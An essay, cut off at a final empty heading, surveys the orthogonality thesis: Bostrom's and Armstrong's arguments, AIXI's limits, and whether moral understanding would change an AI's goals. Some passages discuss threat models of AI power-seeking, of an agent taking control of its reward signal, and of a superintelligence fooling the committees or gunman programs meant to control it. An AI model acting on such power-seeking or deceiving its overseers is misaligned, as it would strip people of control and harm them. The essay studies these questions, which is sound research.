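# The Orthogonality Thesis: Whether Intelligence Constrains Final Goals, and What Incoherent Preferences Cost an Agent

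## What the thesis claims and what it leaves open

The orthogonality thesis is a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence about how an agent's intelligence relates to what it ultimately wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave it its name and its usual wording: in principle, "more or less any level of intelligence" could go together with "more or less any final goal". The name comes from geometry. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on another at right angles to it. A move along one axis forces no move along the other, and almost every point on the graph stands for an agent that could exist. (The picture is loose, since goals have no natural order that would let anyone lay them out along a line.)

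The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom also mentions a machine that counts the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and one that calculates digits of pi forever. Any of these machines could understand physics, markets and human psychology better than anyone alive, and use that understanding to pursue its goal.

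Many people find such a machine hard to believe in. Bostrom thinks this is because they generalise from human minds, which make up a small, tight cluster among possible minds. The political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, yet their brains are nearly identical in structure. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring, because evolution would have shaped it, but a designed mind need not care about any of these for their own sake.

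### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is working out what actions will bring about a given end. The definition doesn't depend on which end the agent chooses. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a post on a philosophy blog, compares this with the way economists talk about rationality. To an economist, someone whose great desire is to count every blade of grass in the world is as rational as anyone else, provided that he orders his aims consistently and acts on them. A philosopher might call the desire itself defective. Bostrom's view is closer to the economist's, but he also requires an intelligent agent to be good at getting what it wants.

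Bostrom tests the definition on a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick next Wednesday. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man might still be a superb planner, which is enough to make him intelligent in the sense the thesis uses.

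A definition this narrow makes the thesis easier to defend, perhaps too easy. Müller and Cannon (2021) raise a similar objection to the wider argument that AI threatens human survival. On their reading, the premise about superintelligence concerns general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence. The argument fails if "intelligence" changes meaning partway through, and if it keeps one meaning, they argue, at least one premise is false. Häggström (2021) replied in defence of the risk argument, but accepted that their reconstruction captures an important part of how researchers in the field reason.

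The main question is whether an agent could plan well enough to outmanoeuvre people yet lack whatever in human intelligence leads people to revise their final goals. A definition of intelligence cannot settle that. Bostrom uses a narrow definition because he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and refusing to call a system intelligent would not make it less powerful.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filling in a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to do it, but most people do, because the trouble caused by not doing it would interfere with nearly everything else they want. The thesis concerns only final goals. Intelligence does affect instrumental goals, since a better planner drops subgoals that turn out to be useless and finds new ones. A counterexample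 would therefore have to be a final goal that high intelligence rules out, rather than a system that changes its plans as it learns more.

### The exceptions Bostrom allows

The phrase "more or less" in the thesis allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold very complicated goals, because complicated goals take up memory. For an agent to have a goal, the goal must also be integrated with the process by which the agent makes decisions, which may take processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A list of aims in a file that a program never reads is not a goal of that program. Finally, an agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

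Stuart Armstrong writes more bluntly in *General purpose intelligence* that the thesis "taken literally, is false". Besides the agent that wants to be an idiot, he describes one that wants to impress people who want it to be an idiot. Another wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it might become, a true statement that such a being could not prove. He fixes the thesis by excluding goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

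Impossible goals need similar treatment. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopaedia entry that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky edited with others, gives the example of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. No agent, however intelligent, can do that, so failing at it is not evidence about how intelligence and goals are related.

These exceptions do little to weaken the thesis. The point about memory limits only what simple minds can want. The other exceptions involve goals about one's own mind or goals that nobody could reach. None of them rules out a highly capable system with a simple, inhuman goal, which is the combination that worries people.

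In a footnote to his paper, Bostrom writes that the thesis implies that almost any pairing of goal and intelligence is logically possible. It does not imply, he adds, that it would be practically easy to give a superintelligent agent (one far more capable than any human) an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, even for someone who already knew how to build the intelligence. Elsewhere in the paper, he says he thinks it would be easier to build an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi than one with human-like values. That is a conjecture about engineering, and the orthogonality thesis is not evidence for it.

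### Three claims under one name

Writers have used the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three different claims. The weakest, the *possibility version*, is that a mind with almost any pairing of intelligence and final goal could exist. Bostrom's definition states this version. It requires only that some such design be possible, so one working example would prove it for a given goal, and a design that cannot take that goal does not refute it. The Arbital entry gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about its own sensory input, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily make AIXI-tl care about creating large diamonds out in the world, but some other design might care about that.

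The *no-extra-difficulty version*, which Arbital calls the strong form, is that an agent with a strange goal need not be any harder to build, or any less efficient, than the goal itself requires. If rich aliens offered humanity a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as those people would be. This claim would be false if such an agent could exist but could keep its goal only through a defect that stopped it from noticing how pointless paperclips are and also made it a worse thinker.

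Researchers disagree about how small the loss of efficiency must be for the thesis to hold. In the discussion beneath the entry, Yudkowsky proposes that the thesis counts as true if a paperclip maximiser could be about 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and roughly as advanced in its technology. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had taken it to mean that the gap in efficiency shrinks towards nothing as systems become more sophisticated. He thought near-certainty was far too much confidence in a claim that strong. Even for a threshold of 50 per cent efficiency, he would say only that the claim was "very likely".

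The *likelihood version* is the claim that the training, selection and development of the systems people will build leave those systems' goals largely independent of their intelligence. A survey of possible minds cannot establish this, because developers do not choose among them at random.

*Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, an essay on how machine learning changes the classic arguments, discusses a closely related idea that the researcher Ben Garfinkel calls the process orthogonality thesis. The idea is that one part of a development process supplies the intelligence, another supplies the goals, and either could vary greatly without affecting the other. Whether this is true depends on the process. Monte Carlo tree search chooses moves in a game by exploring many possible continuations and scoring where they lead. If the sign of every score were reversed, the same search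 would become very good at losing. By contrast, the designers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, guided its search with a great deal of chess-specific advice, which they would have had to rewrite before the machine could lose skillfully. In machine learning, the two parts are even harder to separate. A system acquires its abilities by training towards an objective on a body of data, so the objective and the data shape both its abilities and its goals. A system trained on a very simple objective will never acquire complex skills.

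None of this touches the possibility version. An engineer could, with effort, write Deep Blue a fresh set of heuristics for losing.

Suppose that the text language models learn from carries human values along with human knowledge, so that a model cannot easily absorb one without the other. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes an argument of this kind. It rejects the sharp separation of intelligence from values, arguing that evolved intelligence is value-laden from the start, and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. If that is correct, it is strong evidence against the likelihood version of the thesis, at least for language models. It is hardly evidence against the possibility version, because it doesn't show that nobody could build a capable machine with other values. Conversely, one capable machine with a bizarre goal would prove that such a machine is possible, but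 not that others are likely to resemble it.

Critics accuse defenders of the thesis of switching between a weak claim and stronger ones. When challenged, the critics say, defenders claim only that an intelligent agent could have strange goals, which almost nobody denies. Afterwards they argue as if they had shown that such goals are likely, or even that an agent's intelligence is no guide to its goals. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey argument. The word "orthogonal" makes the switch easier because many people read it as "uncorrelated", which describes the combinations of intelligence and goals that actually occur rather than those that are possible.

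The charge is partly fair. Bostrom does not make the inference, and he explicitly rules it out in a footnote. But in his conclusion he says together that a pi-calculating superintelligence is possible and that it is "probably technically easier" to build, and a hurried reader could well take the first claim as support for the second.

In a comment on the essay about training and deployment, one defender of the older arguments offers a better reply than falling back on what is possible. Someone who thinks only one symbol on a loaded die brings bad luck, and then learns that many do, should worry more about the next roll, even without knowing which way the die is loaded. That seems right as far as it goes, since someone who knows nothing about how AI will be built should take notice on learning that many possible goals are dangerous. The essay's author answers that "a wide range" of possible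 goals is a much weaker claim than "the vast majority", and that people were never wholly ignorant about how AI would turn out, since engineers mostly build things that do what they want. The count of possible goals should matter less as people learn more about how AI is actually built.

### What the thesis contributes to the argument about AI risk

The thesis began as a rebuttal. The same defender recalls that otherwise thoughtful people used to believe a smarter AI would automatically be good, because it would be smart enough to work out what is right. Another participant in that discussion reports that Yudkowsky himself once dismissed research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to want what their makers intend) because he thought that moral truths motivate anyone who grasps them. If the thesis is true, an AI's intelligence does not guarantee that it will be good. Bostrom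 concludes that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence, humility and scientific curiosity.

The thesis removes the assurance that a superintelligent agent would be benevolent because of its intelligence, but it does not by itself give a reason to expect harm. It allows for a superintelligent agent devoted to human welfare just as it allows for one devoted to paperclips. The Arbital entry concludes that people can build a nice AI and can also get it wrong, in which case the AI will not decide to be nice on its own. It would not necessarily be good news if the thesis turned out to be false. The entry reports that Christiano gives some weight to the possibility that only certain goals can remain stable in powerful systems, and that human-friendly goals are not among them.

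The argument needs other premises to get from "no guarantee" to "danger". In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) lists two: that aligning an agent is hard, or at least that it is hard to be sure of success before the agent is deployed, and that a superhuman agent which values power would be catastrophic for humanity. Both draw on instrumental convergence, the idea that some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, protecting one's final goals from change and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. If so, we can expect many capable agents to pursue these instrumental goals, even without knowing what those agents ultimately want.

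Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this idea because something may help with an agent's goal without the agent pursuing it, and an agent may pursue something without pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So the defender of the risk argument has to show that artificial agents would care so little about everything else that they would accept disempowering humanity. Thorstad argues that the leading defences do not show this. A defender can reply that human scruples are themselves final goals, and that the orthogonality thesis does not guarantee that a machine will have any. That is true, so the question becomes which final goals real development produces. Tarsney, who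 thinks the convergence claim is at least partly right, says he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

### Utility functions and three meanings of coherence

Much of this debate treats an agent as having a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent chooses the plan with the highest expected utility. It calculates a plan's expected utility, Σ p(o)·u(o), by multiplying the utility u(o) of each possible outcome o by the probability p(o) that the plan leads to it, then adding up the results.

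As Tarsney points out, maximising expected utility is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes, so assuming that an agent does it tells us how the agent pursues its goals but nothing about what they are. For example, a paperclip maximiser might assign a utility of 0 to no paperclips, 0.1 to a hundred and 1 to a thousand. A plan certain to yield a hundred scores 0.1, while a plan with a one-in-five chance of a thousand, and otherwise none, scores 0.2, so the machine gambles. A machine that prefers fewer paperclips might assign 1 to none, 0.9 to a hundred and 0 to a thousand. The same procedure then selects the safe plan, which scores 0.9 against 0.8 for the gamble.

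Some preferences, however, fit no utility function. If an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, then tea needs a higher number than coffee, coffee than juice, and juice than tea, which is impossible. Preferences are coherent if they avoid such cycles and meet the other consistency conditions that a utility function requires. Decision theorists use "coherent" in this sense when they discuss money pumps, which are series of trades that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together leave it worse off by its own standards.

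People also call an agent coherent when it has a single unified goal, but this is different from having coherent preferences. A machine that wants both paperclips and staples has coherent preferences if it always counts one staple as worth two paperclips. A collector who cares only about paperclips can still have incoherent preferences, for example by preferring red ones to blue, blue to green and green to red. Bostrom remarks that human goals can be inconsistent in content, and that some people might want to change some of theirs for that reason.

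In a third sense, the word means that an agent does the same thing each time it is in the same situation. An agent with circular preferences may repeat the same cycle of choices every day, and an agent with consistent preferences may toss a coin whenever two options are equally good. So a researcher who asks an AI model the same question a hundred times and counts how often the answer changes has measured how repeatable its behaviour is. Finding out whether the model has consistent preferences, or whether it has one goal or several, takes a different test.

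## The argument that a capable planner can serve any goal

The main positive argument for the possibility version of the thesis starts from a machine with three parts. A world model predicts the outcome of each action open to the machine. An evaluator scores each predicted outcome, as a utility function does. A search procedure looks for the action whose predicted outcome scores highest. An engineer can change the machine's final goal by replacing the evaluator. The model's predictions remain as accurate and the search as thorough, so the machine is no less intelligent. Bostrom's summary is that intelligent search for the best plans can serve any goal.

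Suppose a machine running a factory can take action A, which would yield 90 paperclips and 10 cures for a disease, or action B, which would yield 20 paperclips and 70 cures. A machine whose evaluator counts only paperclips scores A at 90 and B at 20, so it does A. A machine whose evaluator counts only cures scores them at 10 and 70, so it does B. Both machines use the same facts, and each picks the better action for its goal. Mixed goals work the same way. If a cure is worth w paperclips, A scores 90 + 10w and B scores 20 + 70w, so the machine does B when w is above 7/6. Each value of w is a different final goal, and an engineer can switch between them by changing only that number.

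The example makes three assumptions. First, the world model must predict whatever the new evaluator scores. If it tracked wire and sales but not patients, the second evaluator would have nothing to count. Second, the search must not use shortcuts that suit only the old goal. If it discarded every plan that made fewer than 50 paperclips before scoring, it would discard B whichever evaluator the engineer put in. Third, the machine must be able to compute the score in a reasonable time.

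Arbital raises the objection that this proves too much. If an engineer can replace the part that ranks outcomes, she can presumably also replace the part that does sums, and build a brilliant machine that believes 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital accepts that the objection works against the crudest argument for the thesis, which is that the space of possible minds is so large that some mind in it must want almost anything. The objection works less well against the three-part machine. A planner that believes 2 + 2 = 5 will do badly at almost any goal because it will make mistakes such as ordering the wrong amount of wire, and ranking paperclips above cures doesn't cause mistakes of that kind.

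### AIXI, an ideal planner

Stuart Armstrong's 2013 paper, *General purpose intelligence*, gives a longer version of the argument. It moves from agents that exist only in mathematics to agents that could physically exist, and then to agents that people could build. Armstrong defines goals loosely, by behaviour. An agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. For example, if a system ends up making ice cream whatever happens to it, making ice cream is one of its goals.

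His mathematical example is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It does not know what environment it is in, so it considers every environment a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−K), so a ten-bit environment gets about a thousand times the weight of a twenty-bit one. As observations come in, AIXI reduces the weight of environments in which they were unlikely. It then chooses the course of action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the environments by weight.

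No computer could run AIXI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as more a formal definition than an algorithm, because it is only "limit-computable", meaning that a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right answer but can never detect that they have settled.

Armstrong argues that any measurable goal can be paired with a signal that rewards an agent for bringing about the states of the world that satisfy the goal. AIXI, which he calls the theoretically best agent of its kind, works with any reward signal. So in theory there is a supremely intelligent agent for every measurable goal.

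The claim that AIXI is the best possible agent has not held up well. Hutter's own exposition, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, refers to strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. But AIXI's starting beliefs depend on the lengths of programs, which in turn depend on the imaginary computer chosen to run them. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a bad choice of computer can make AIXI behave very badly. In one example, AIXI starts out nearly certain that the world will treat it normally as long as it follows some fixed policy, but will give it zero reward forever if it deviates. As long as AIXI expects some reward from the policy, it sticks to it and never finds out that this belief is false. The policy can be anything a computer could carry out, however stupid. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*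 (2025) still calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard, but repeats the warning about bad starting beliefs.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does better in one environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property once the environments include all the computable ones, so it does not set AIXI apart. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start with a good deal of knowledge about Earth would do better here than AIXI. AIXI starts without that knowledge, so it would not be safe to let it drive a car.

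But Armstrong's argument requires only a very capable planner that can be given any goal, so it doesn't depend on the claim that AIXI is best. Leike and Hutter's proof holds whatever the rewards stand for, so bad starting beliefs are as dangerous to a machine rewarded for cures as to one rewarded for paperclips.

The reward signal is a bigger problem, because AIXI maximizes reward and would make paperclips only to get it. If it could control the signal directly, it would have no further reason to make them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give it. They therefore replace the reward with a utility function that scores the agent's whole history of actions and observations, and prove that a best policy still exists if the function is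 continuous. Continuity roughly means that a long enough initial stretch of the history nearly determines the score, whatever happens afterwards.

Without that condition, there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, an agent is rewarded only the first time it presses a button, and pressing at step t earns 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 2 earns 1/2, and pressing at step 1,000 earns 0.999. Waiting one more step before pressing always earns more, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. This limits what "optimal" can mean more than it limits intelligence, since a sensible agent could press at step 1,000 and accept 0.999.

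Wyeth and Hutter's agent is close to the machine with the replaceable evaluator, but its utility function covers only what the agent does and observes. A paperclip in a sealed warehouse therefore affects the agent's utility only through its effect on what the agent observes. Connecting a goal to things in the world is itself a hard problem, which Armstrong mentions in a footnote and sets aside.

### From ideal agents to physical ones

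We may learn little about agents that could exist by studying one that no computer could run. In the discussion beneath the Arbital entry, Paul Christiano writes that the only robust argument for orthogonality is that agents with unlimited computing power are probably orthogonal, and that this "doesn't speak to efficiency". Arbital replies, in effect, that the burden of proof is on those who doubt the thesis. Researchers have written down agent designs that leave the choice of utility function open. Although these designs need unrealistic amounts of computing power, nobody has given a reason why an engineer could make them practical for an agent that promotes happiness but not for one that makes paperclips.

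Armstrong uses a thought experiment to try to extend the argument to AIs that could run in our world. A super-agent with AIXI's impossible resources and some goal G is given the task of designing such an AI to achieve G. It would design the most effective one possible. The super-agent could never exist, but the argument only requires that the AI it designs could.

I don't think this can carry much weight on its own.

 

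The super-agent will find the best physically possible agent for pursuing G, but that agent would still be clumsy if finite minds could pursue G only clumsily. The super-agent might also find that the most effective design is an AI that has a different goal and brings about G while pursuing it.

The thought experiment is more useful for showing what someone who rejects the thesis must accept. On Armstrong's account, they must hold that for some goal G, no efficient real-world algorithm with that goal can exist. It should follow that a designer with unlimited resources would fail to make one, and so would a human society that spent a million years trying because a powerful being had threatened to destroy it if it failed. Neither training nor evolutionary pressure could produce such an agent. Even a rich and highly motivated society, human or alien, could not achieve G by its own efforts. Armstrong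 thinks the claim about human societies contradicts everything we know about human nature.

He admits that these claims all derive from the first, so they are not independent evidence. The claim about human societies doesn't clearly follow from the first, because people who make paperclips under threat have survival as their final goal and make paperclips as a means to it. Someone who denies the thesis can agree that these people would make paperclips very well and still hold that no intelligent being could want paperclips for their own sake.

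### Making paperclips for pay

Eliezer Yudkowsky's payment argument, in the Arbital entry, addresses this gap. To earn the aliens' money, people would need to work out how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and how to find a policy that produces a lot of them. These are questions of fact, and the answers don't depend on why someone asks. So a machine could answer them equally well without being paid, and act on the answers because it wants paperclips. People working for the aliens would still grow food, since they could see that starving would cut production. The machine could likewise see what it needed to keep itself running.

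The argument applies only to goals that someone could make progress on if paid to. Yudkowsky's example of a goal it doesn't cover is making a cryptographic hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible, because nobody would know how to begin, however much they were paid.

A critic might reply that a machine without curiosity would ignore electromagnetism, which has no obvious connection with paperclips, and would fall behind machines that enjoy learning. Yudkowsky answers that the critic is claiming to know a better way of making paperclips than the machine does. A competent machine would also know that research tends to help it make more paperclips, and would do research for that reason.

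This is convincing for a machine that already knows a lot, but less so for one that is still learning. People learn many things out of curiosity before they know what use they will have for them. Leike and Hutter say that even AIXI doesn't explore enough, which is why it never escapes its bad starting beliefs. One remedy they mention is to add a component that makes it explore more. This could help a paperclip maximiser as well as any other agent, so the difficulty seems to be how to design a good learner, not which goals it can have.

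Another objection is that agents that want resources for their own sake will always be better at getting them than agents that want them as a means to making paperclips. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* replies that any competent agent constantly has to take steps toward a goal without spoiling later ones. Fetching milk from the refrigerator in order to drink it is hardly more difficult than fetching it for its own sake.

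### What people could build

In an earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong claimed that if people could build human-level AI at all, they could give it almost any final goal. In the published version, he says only that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on what an agent's goals could be, and he accepts that his arguments do not prove the thesis for agents people could build. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the new wording sounds like a claim that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any set of motivations. Armstrong probably meant that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, which is the most his arguments support.

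The claim is trivial for some designs. If programmers write a utility function into an AI and the AI acts on it, they can write in a different one. But a utility function may only be an observer's summary of how a system behaves, in which case the system contains no utility function to replace. Armstrong accepts that neural networks, evolved programs and human beings may be like this, so he offers other arguments for them.

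One of Armstrong's arguments is that human goals already vary enormously, from those of saints to those of serial killers. If a person has ever had a goal, he argues, people who could build human-level AI could build one with a similar goal. This is most plausible if the AI is a digital copy of that person's brain, and a reasonable guess for other designs. Builders could then push the AI's goals further by training, or perhaps by surgery. Armstrong imagines taking a charity worker obsessed with saving lives in distant countries and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips", though he calls this idea more speculative.

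One of Armstrong's proposals starts from a person with a gun to their head, who may put great effort and skill into almost any task. It combines the gunman and the victim in one AI system. The gunman is a simple program that measures progress towards a chosen goal and punishes or erases the rest of the system if progress is poor. The victim is a human-level AI whose overriding goal is its own survival. Viewed from outside, the whole system pursues the chosen goal with human-level intelligence.

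The combined system has that goal by Armstrong's behavioural definition. It is less clear whether this is a final goal, because the system's only intelligent part wants to survive. Armstrong says that a humanlike victim would soon adopt the goal, as hostages sometimes come to sympathise with their captors, but an AI need not be humanlike. The victim is also cleverer than the gunman and has good reason to fool or disable him.

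Armstrong describes two ways the thesis could fail for superhuman AI. *Incompleteness* means that there are large categories of goals that no human-designed superintelligence could have. *Convergence* means that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness would refute the thesis, but people more often argue for convergence, which is harder to defend. To challenge convergence, Armstrong quotes a commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

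His best argument at this level uses an oracle, a superintelligent AI that answers questions about the world accurately. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the oracle what would result from each of its options and pick the one that best serves G. Together they would act as a superintelligence with that goal. This is the same design as the three-part machine, with the oracle as the world model. Someone who denies that it could work has to say that superhuman prediction is available only to agents with certain goals.

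The argument assumes that somebody can build an oracle that answers honestly. If the human-level AI proposes all the plans, the pair may never consider the brilliant ones, so the AI would have to ask the oracle for plans as well as predictions. An oracle with goals of its own could then slant its suggestions.

Armstrong suggests other tricks, such as having a committee of human-level AIs devoted to G check everything a superintelligence does, though he concedes that this would fail if the superintelligence could fool any committee. Or people might promise a kindly AI a large reward for serving G for a day, switch it off in the evening, and start a fresh copy the next morning. He says that anyone who denies the thesis must believe that no such trick could ever work and that superintelligent AIs "simply cannot be controlled". Many people who worry about AI find this quite believable, though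 he means it to sound extravagant. Controlling a superintelligence so that it serves G is also different from building one that wants G.

### Goals that are hard to specify or must be learned

The replaceable-evaluator argument is strongest for systems whose evaluator is a separate part, such as a game-playing tree search, which plays expertly to lose if someone reverses the sign of its scores. Where the goal is spread through a system's habits and shortcuts, there may be no separate evaluator to replace. A separate objection is that any mind with limited computing power must have its goal spread out in this way. Trained language models also have no labelled evaluator. Armstrong's gunman and oracle avoid the problem by putting an evaluator outside the part that does the hard thinking, but this works only if the evaluator can measure the goal and the rest of the system cannot deceive it.

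The freedom to insert any evaluator is also little help to someone who cannot write the one they want. Armstrong notes that programmers may give an AI exactly the goal they intended and only later realise that it wasn't what they really wanted. Even paperclips are harder to define than they seem. A commenter on the Arbital entry wonders whether a paperclip maximiser might interpret "paperclip" more loosely once it learns that static electricity can hold papers together. A goal such as human welfare leaves far more room for such surprises.

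Yudkowsky leaves goals about the agent's own reasoning out of the thesis. The evaluator in the factory example scores outcomes, regardless of how the machine chose them. No such score can express the goal "make paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips," because that goal restricts the reasoning itself. Yudkowsky does include the problem of how an agent ensures that it keeps pursuing its goal. He says the thesis would be in trouble if this turned out to be especially difficult for every goal except being nice to all sapient life.

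The argument shows how a system would plan once it had a goal, but not whether developers' training would give it that goal. Arbital uses the term "value loadability" for the further claim that at least one practical method of building advanced AI would let people choose its goals freely. Christiano doubts that this can be assumed. Trainers might be able to supervise a system adequately only on goals about its own sensory data, such as keeping a reward signal high. In that case, they could train it to want a high reward signal but not to want paperclips.

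## Whether understanding morality would change an agent's goals

The three-part machine keeps its final goal however much it learns, because nothing that enters its world model changes its evaluator. Some philosophers doubt that a very intelligent mind would work like this. If it can learn anything, it might learn that its goal is not worth having, and then give the goal up. The objection has four steps:

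1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone wants or believes.
2. Any agent that is intelligent enough will discover these truths.
3. An agent that sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it.
4. This motivation is stronger than the agent's other motives.

It would follow that every sufficiently intelligent agent acts morally, whatever goal it started with.

A critic needs to reject only one of the steps. Moral anti-realists think there are no moral truths for a machine to find. A moral realist might believe in these truths but doubt that reasoning leads to them. Reasoning can make an agent's beliefs more consistent, but there may be many consistent moralities, in which case the one an agent reaches will depend on the beliefs it started with. An agent might also know what is right and not care, as an atheist can know what a religion forbids without wanting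 to obey. Philosophers who think this is possible reject motivational internalism, the view that moral judgement always brings some motivation. Or an agent might be motivated to do what is right but do something else, like a smoker who wants to give up but wants a cigarette more.

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. So at most 41 per cent held both views, and probably fewer did, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. The argument's other steps make its conclusion less likely still. Someone who is 70 per cent confident in each of the four steps, given the ones before it, should be about 24 per cent confident in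 the conclusion.

A one-in-four chance would still matter to a forecast about AI. But the steps refute the possibility version of the thesis only if they hold for every possible agent above some level of intelligence. If they failed for some strange minds but held for most minds that people are likely to build, they would count against only the likelihood version.

A moral superintelligence also might not be good for people. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, cites a possibility from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). If the true morality is to maximise pleasure, a machine that acted on it would convert all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are nowhere near the best arrangement for this, so the machine would kill everyone. Bostrom suggested a compromise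 in which people keep the Milky Way and the machine gets the other galaxies.

### Beliefs and desires

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A driver who believes that the bridge ahead has collapsed will stop if she wants to stay alive, but the same belief would not stop a driver who wanted to die. On this view, moral beliefs also lead to action only when combined with a desire, such as the desire to do what is right. So a paperclip maximiser could know that melting down a hospital for its steel would be wrong, and use this knowledge only to predict who would try to stop it.

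The three-part machine follows Hume's pattern, with its world model serving as belief and its evaluator as desire. That doesn't show that every mind works this way. Bostrom accepts that Hume's theory supports the thesis, but describes three ways the thesis could hold without it.

Bostrom suggests that an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation that comes from its beliefs. Häggström gives a human example, an addict who robs his poor old mother to buy heroin. A moral realist can answer that strong desires sometimes fade when people think about them. Bostrom therefore needs a desire that reflection cannot weaken. A machine could have such a desire if nothing in its world model could alter its evaluator, but the argument also requires that a machine built this way could be sufficiently intelligent.

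Bostrom also suggests that a very intelligent agent might never acquire the moral beliefs that would motivate it. Fully understanding moral facts may require a special faculty, and an agent could plan very well without it, much as someone with no sense of smell could be an excellent chemist.

His remaining suggestion is a system that has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires but that its builders could still direct at any goal. Arguments about the effects of moral beliefs might not apply to it, but nobody has shown that such a system could be highly intelligent.

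Dung takes on a harder task than Bostrom by granting the realist a strong form of internalism, on which anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Many internalists claim this only about people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

The standard argument against strong internalism appeals to amoralists, such as a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives wise advice but feels no inclination at all to do what she says people ought to do. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she is making genuine moral judgements. Perhaps when she says "ought", she is only reporting what other people call right.

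Dung concludes that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about how intelligent agents will behave. If the word "cook" applied only to people who enjoy cooking, all cooks would enjoy cooking, but learning recipes still wouldn't make anyone enjoy it. Similarly, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong while turning everyone into paperclips. Dung finds no comfort in the strong internalist's reply, which would have to be that the superintelligence didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

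A realist could reply that such a machine has failed to understand something, even though it is supposed to understand more than any human. Better reasoning might supply a missing piece of knowledge, but a machine that lacks only a motive could reason forever without acquiring one. On the internalist accounts that Dung discusses, the amoralist's judgements don't count as moral because they don't motivate her, but this doesn't make her reasoning defective. A realist who thinks that understanding why pain is bad already involves caring about it would reject those accounts.

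Dung also considers the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, a system that became superintelligent would probably have acquired moral abilities along the way. Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, not abilities. A superintelligence might be the best moral philosopher ever and have no interest in acting on its conclusions. Bostrom had already written in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit.

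This counts against the claim that moral skill guarantees moral conduct. It is less effective against Railton, because responding appropriately to someone's suffering seems to involve more than being able to write a good paper about it. Railton's claim is about what usually develops together, so settling it would require evidence about how minds learn.

People sometimes revise their final goals after thinking about them, so Dung needs to explain why a machine would not. He suggests that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. That is hard to accept, because hunger strikers starve themselves for a cause, and it seems wrong to describe that cause as a means to getting food. His better suggestion is that the process that gives an AI its goals may be separate from its reasoning, even if the two are mixed in people.

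### The conduct of ethics professors

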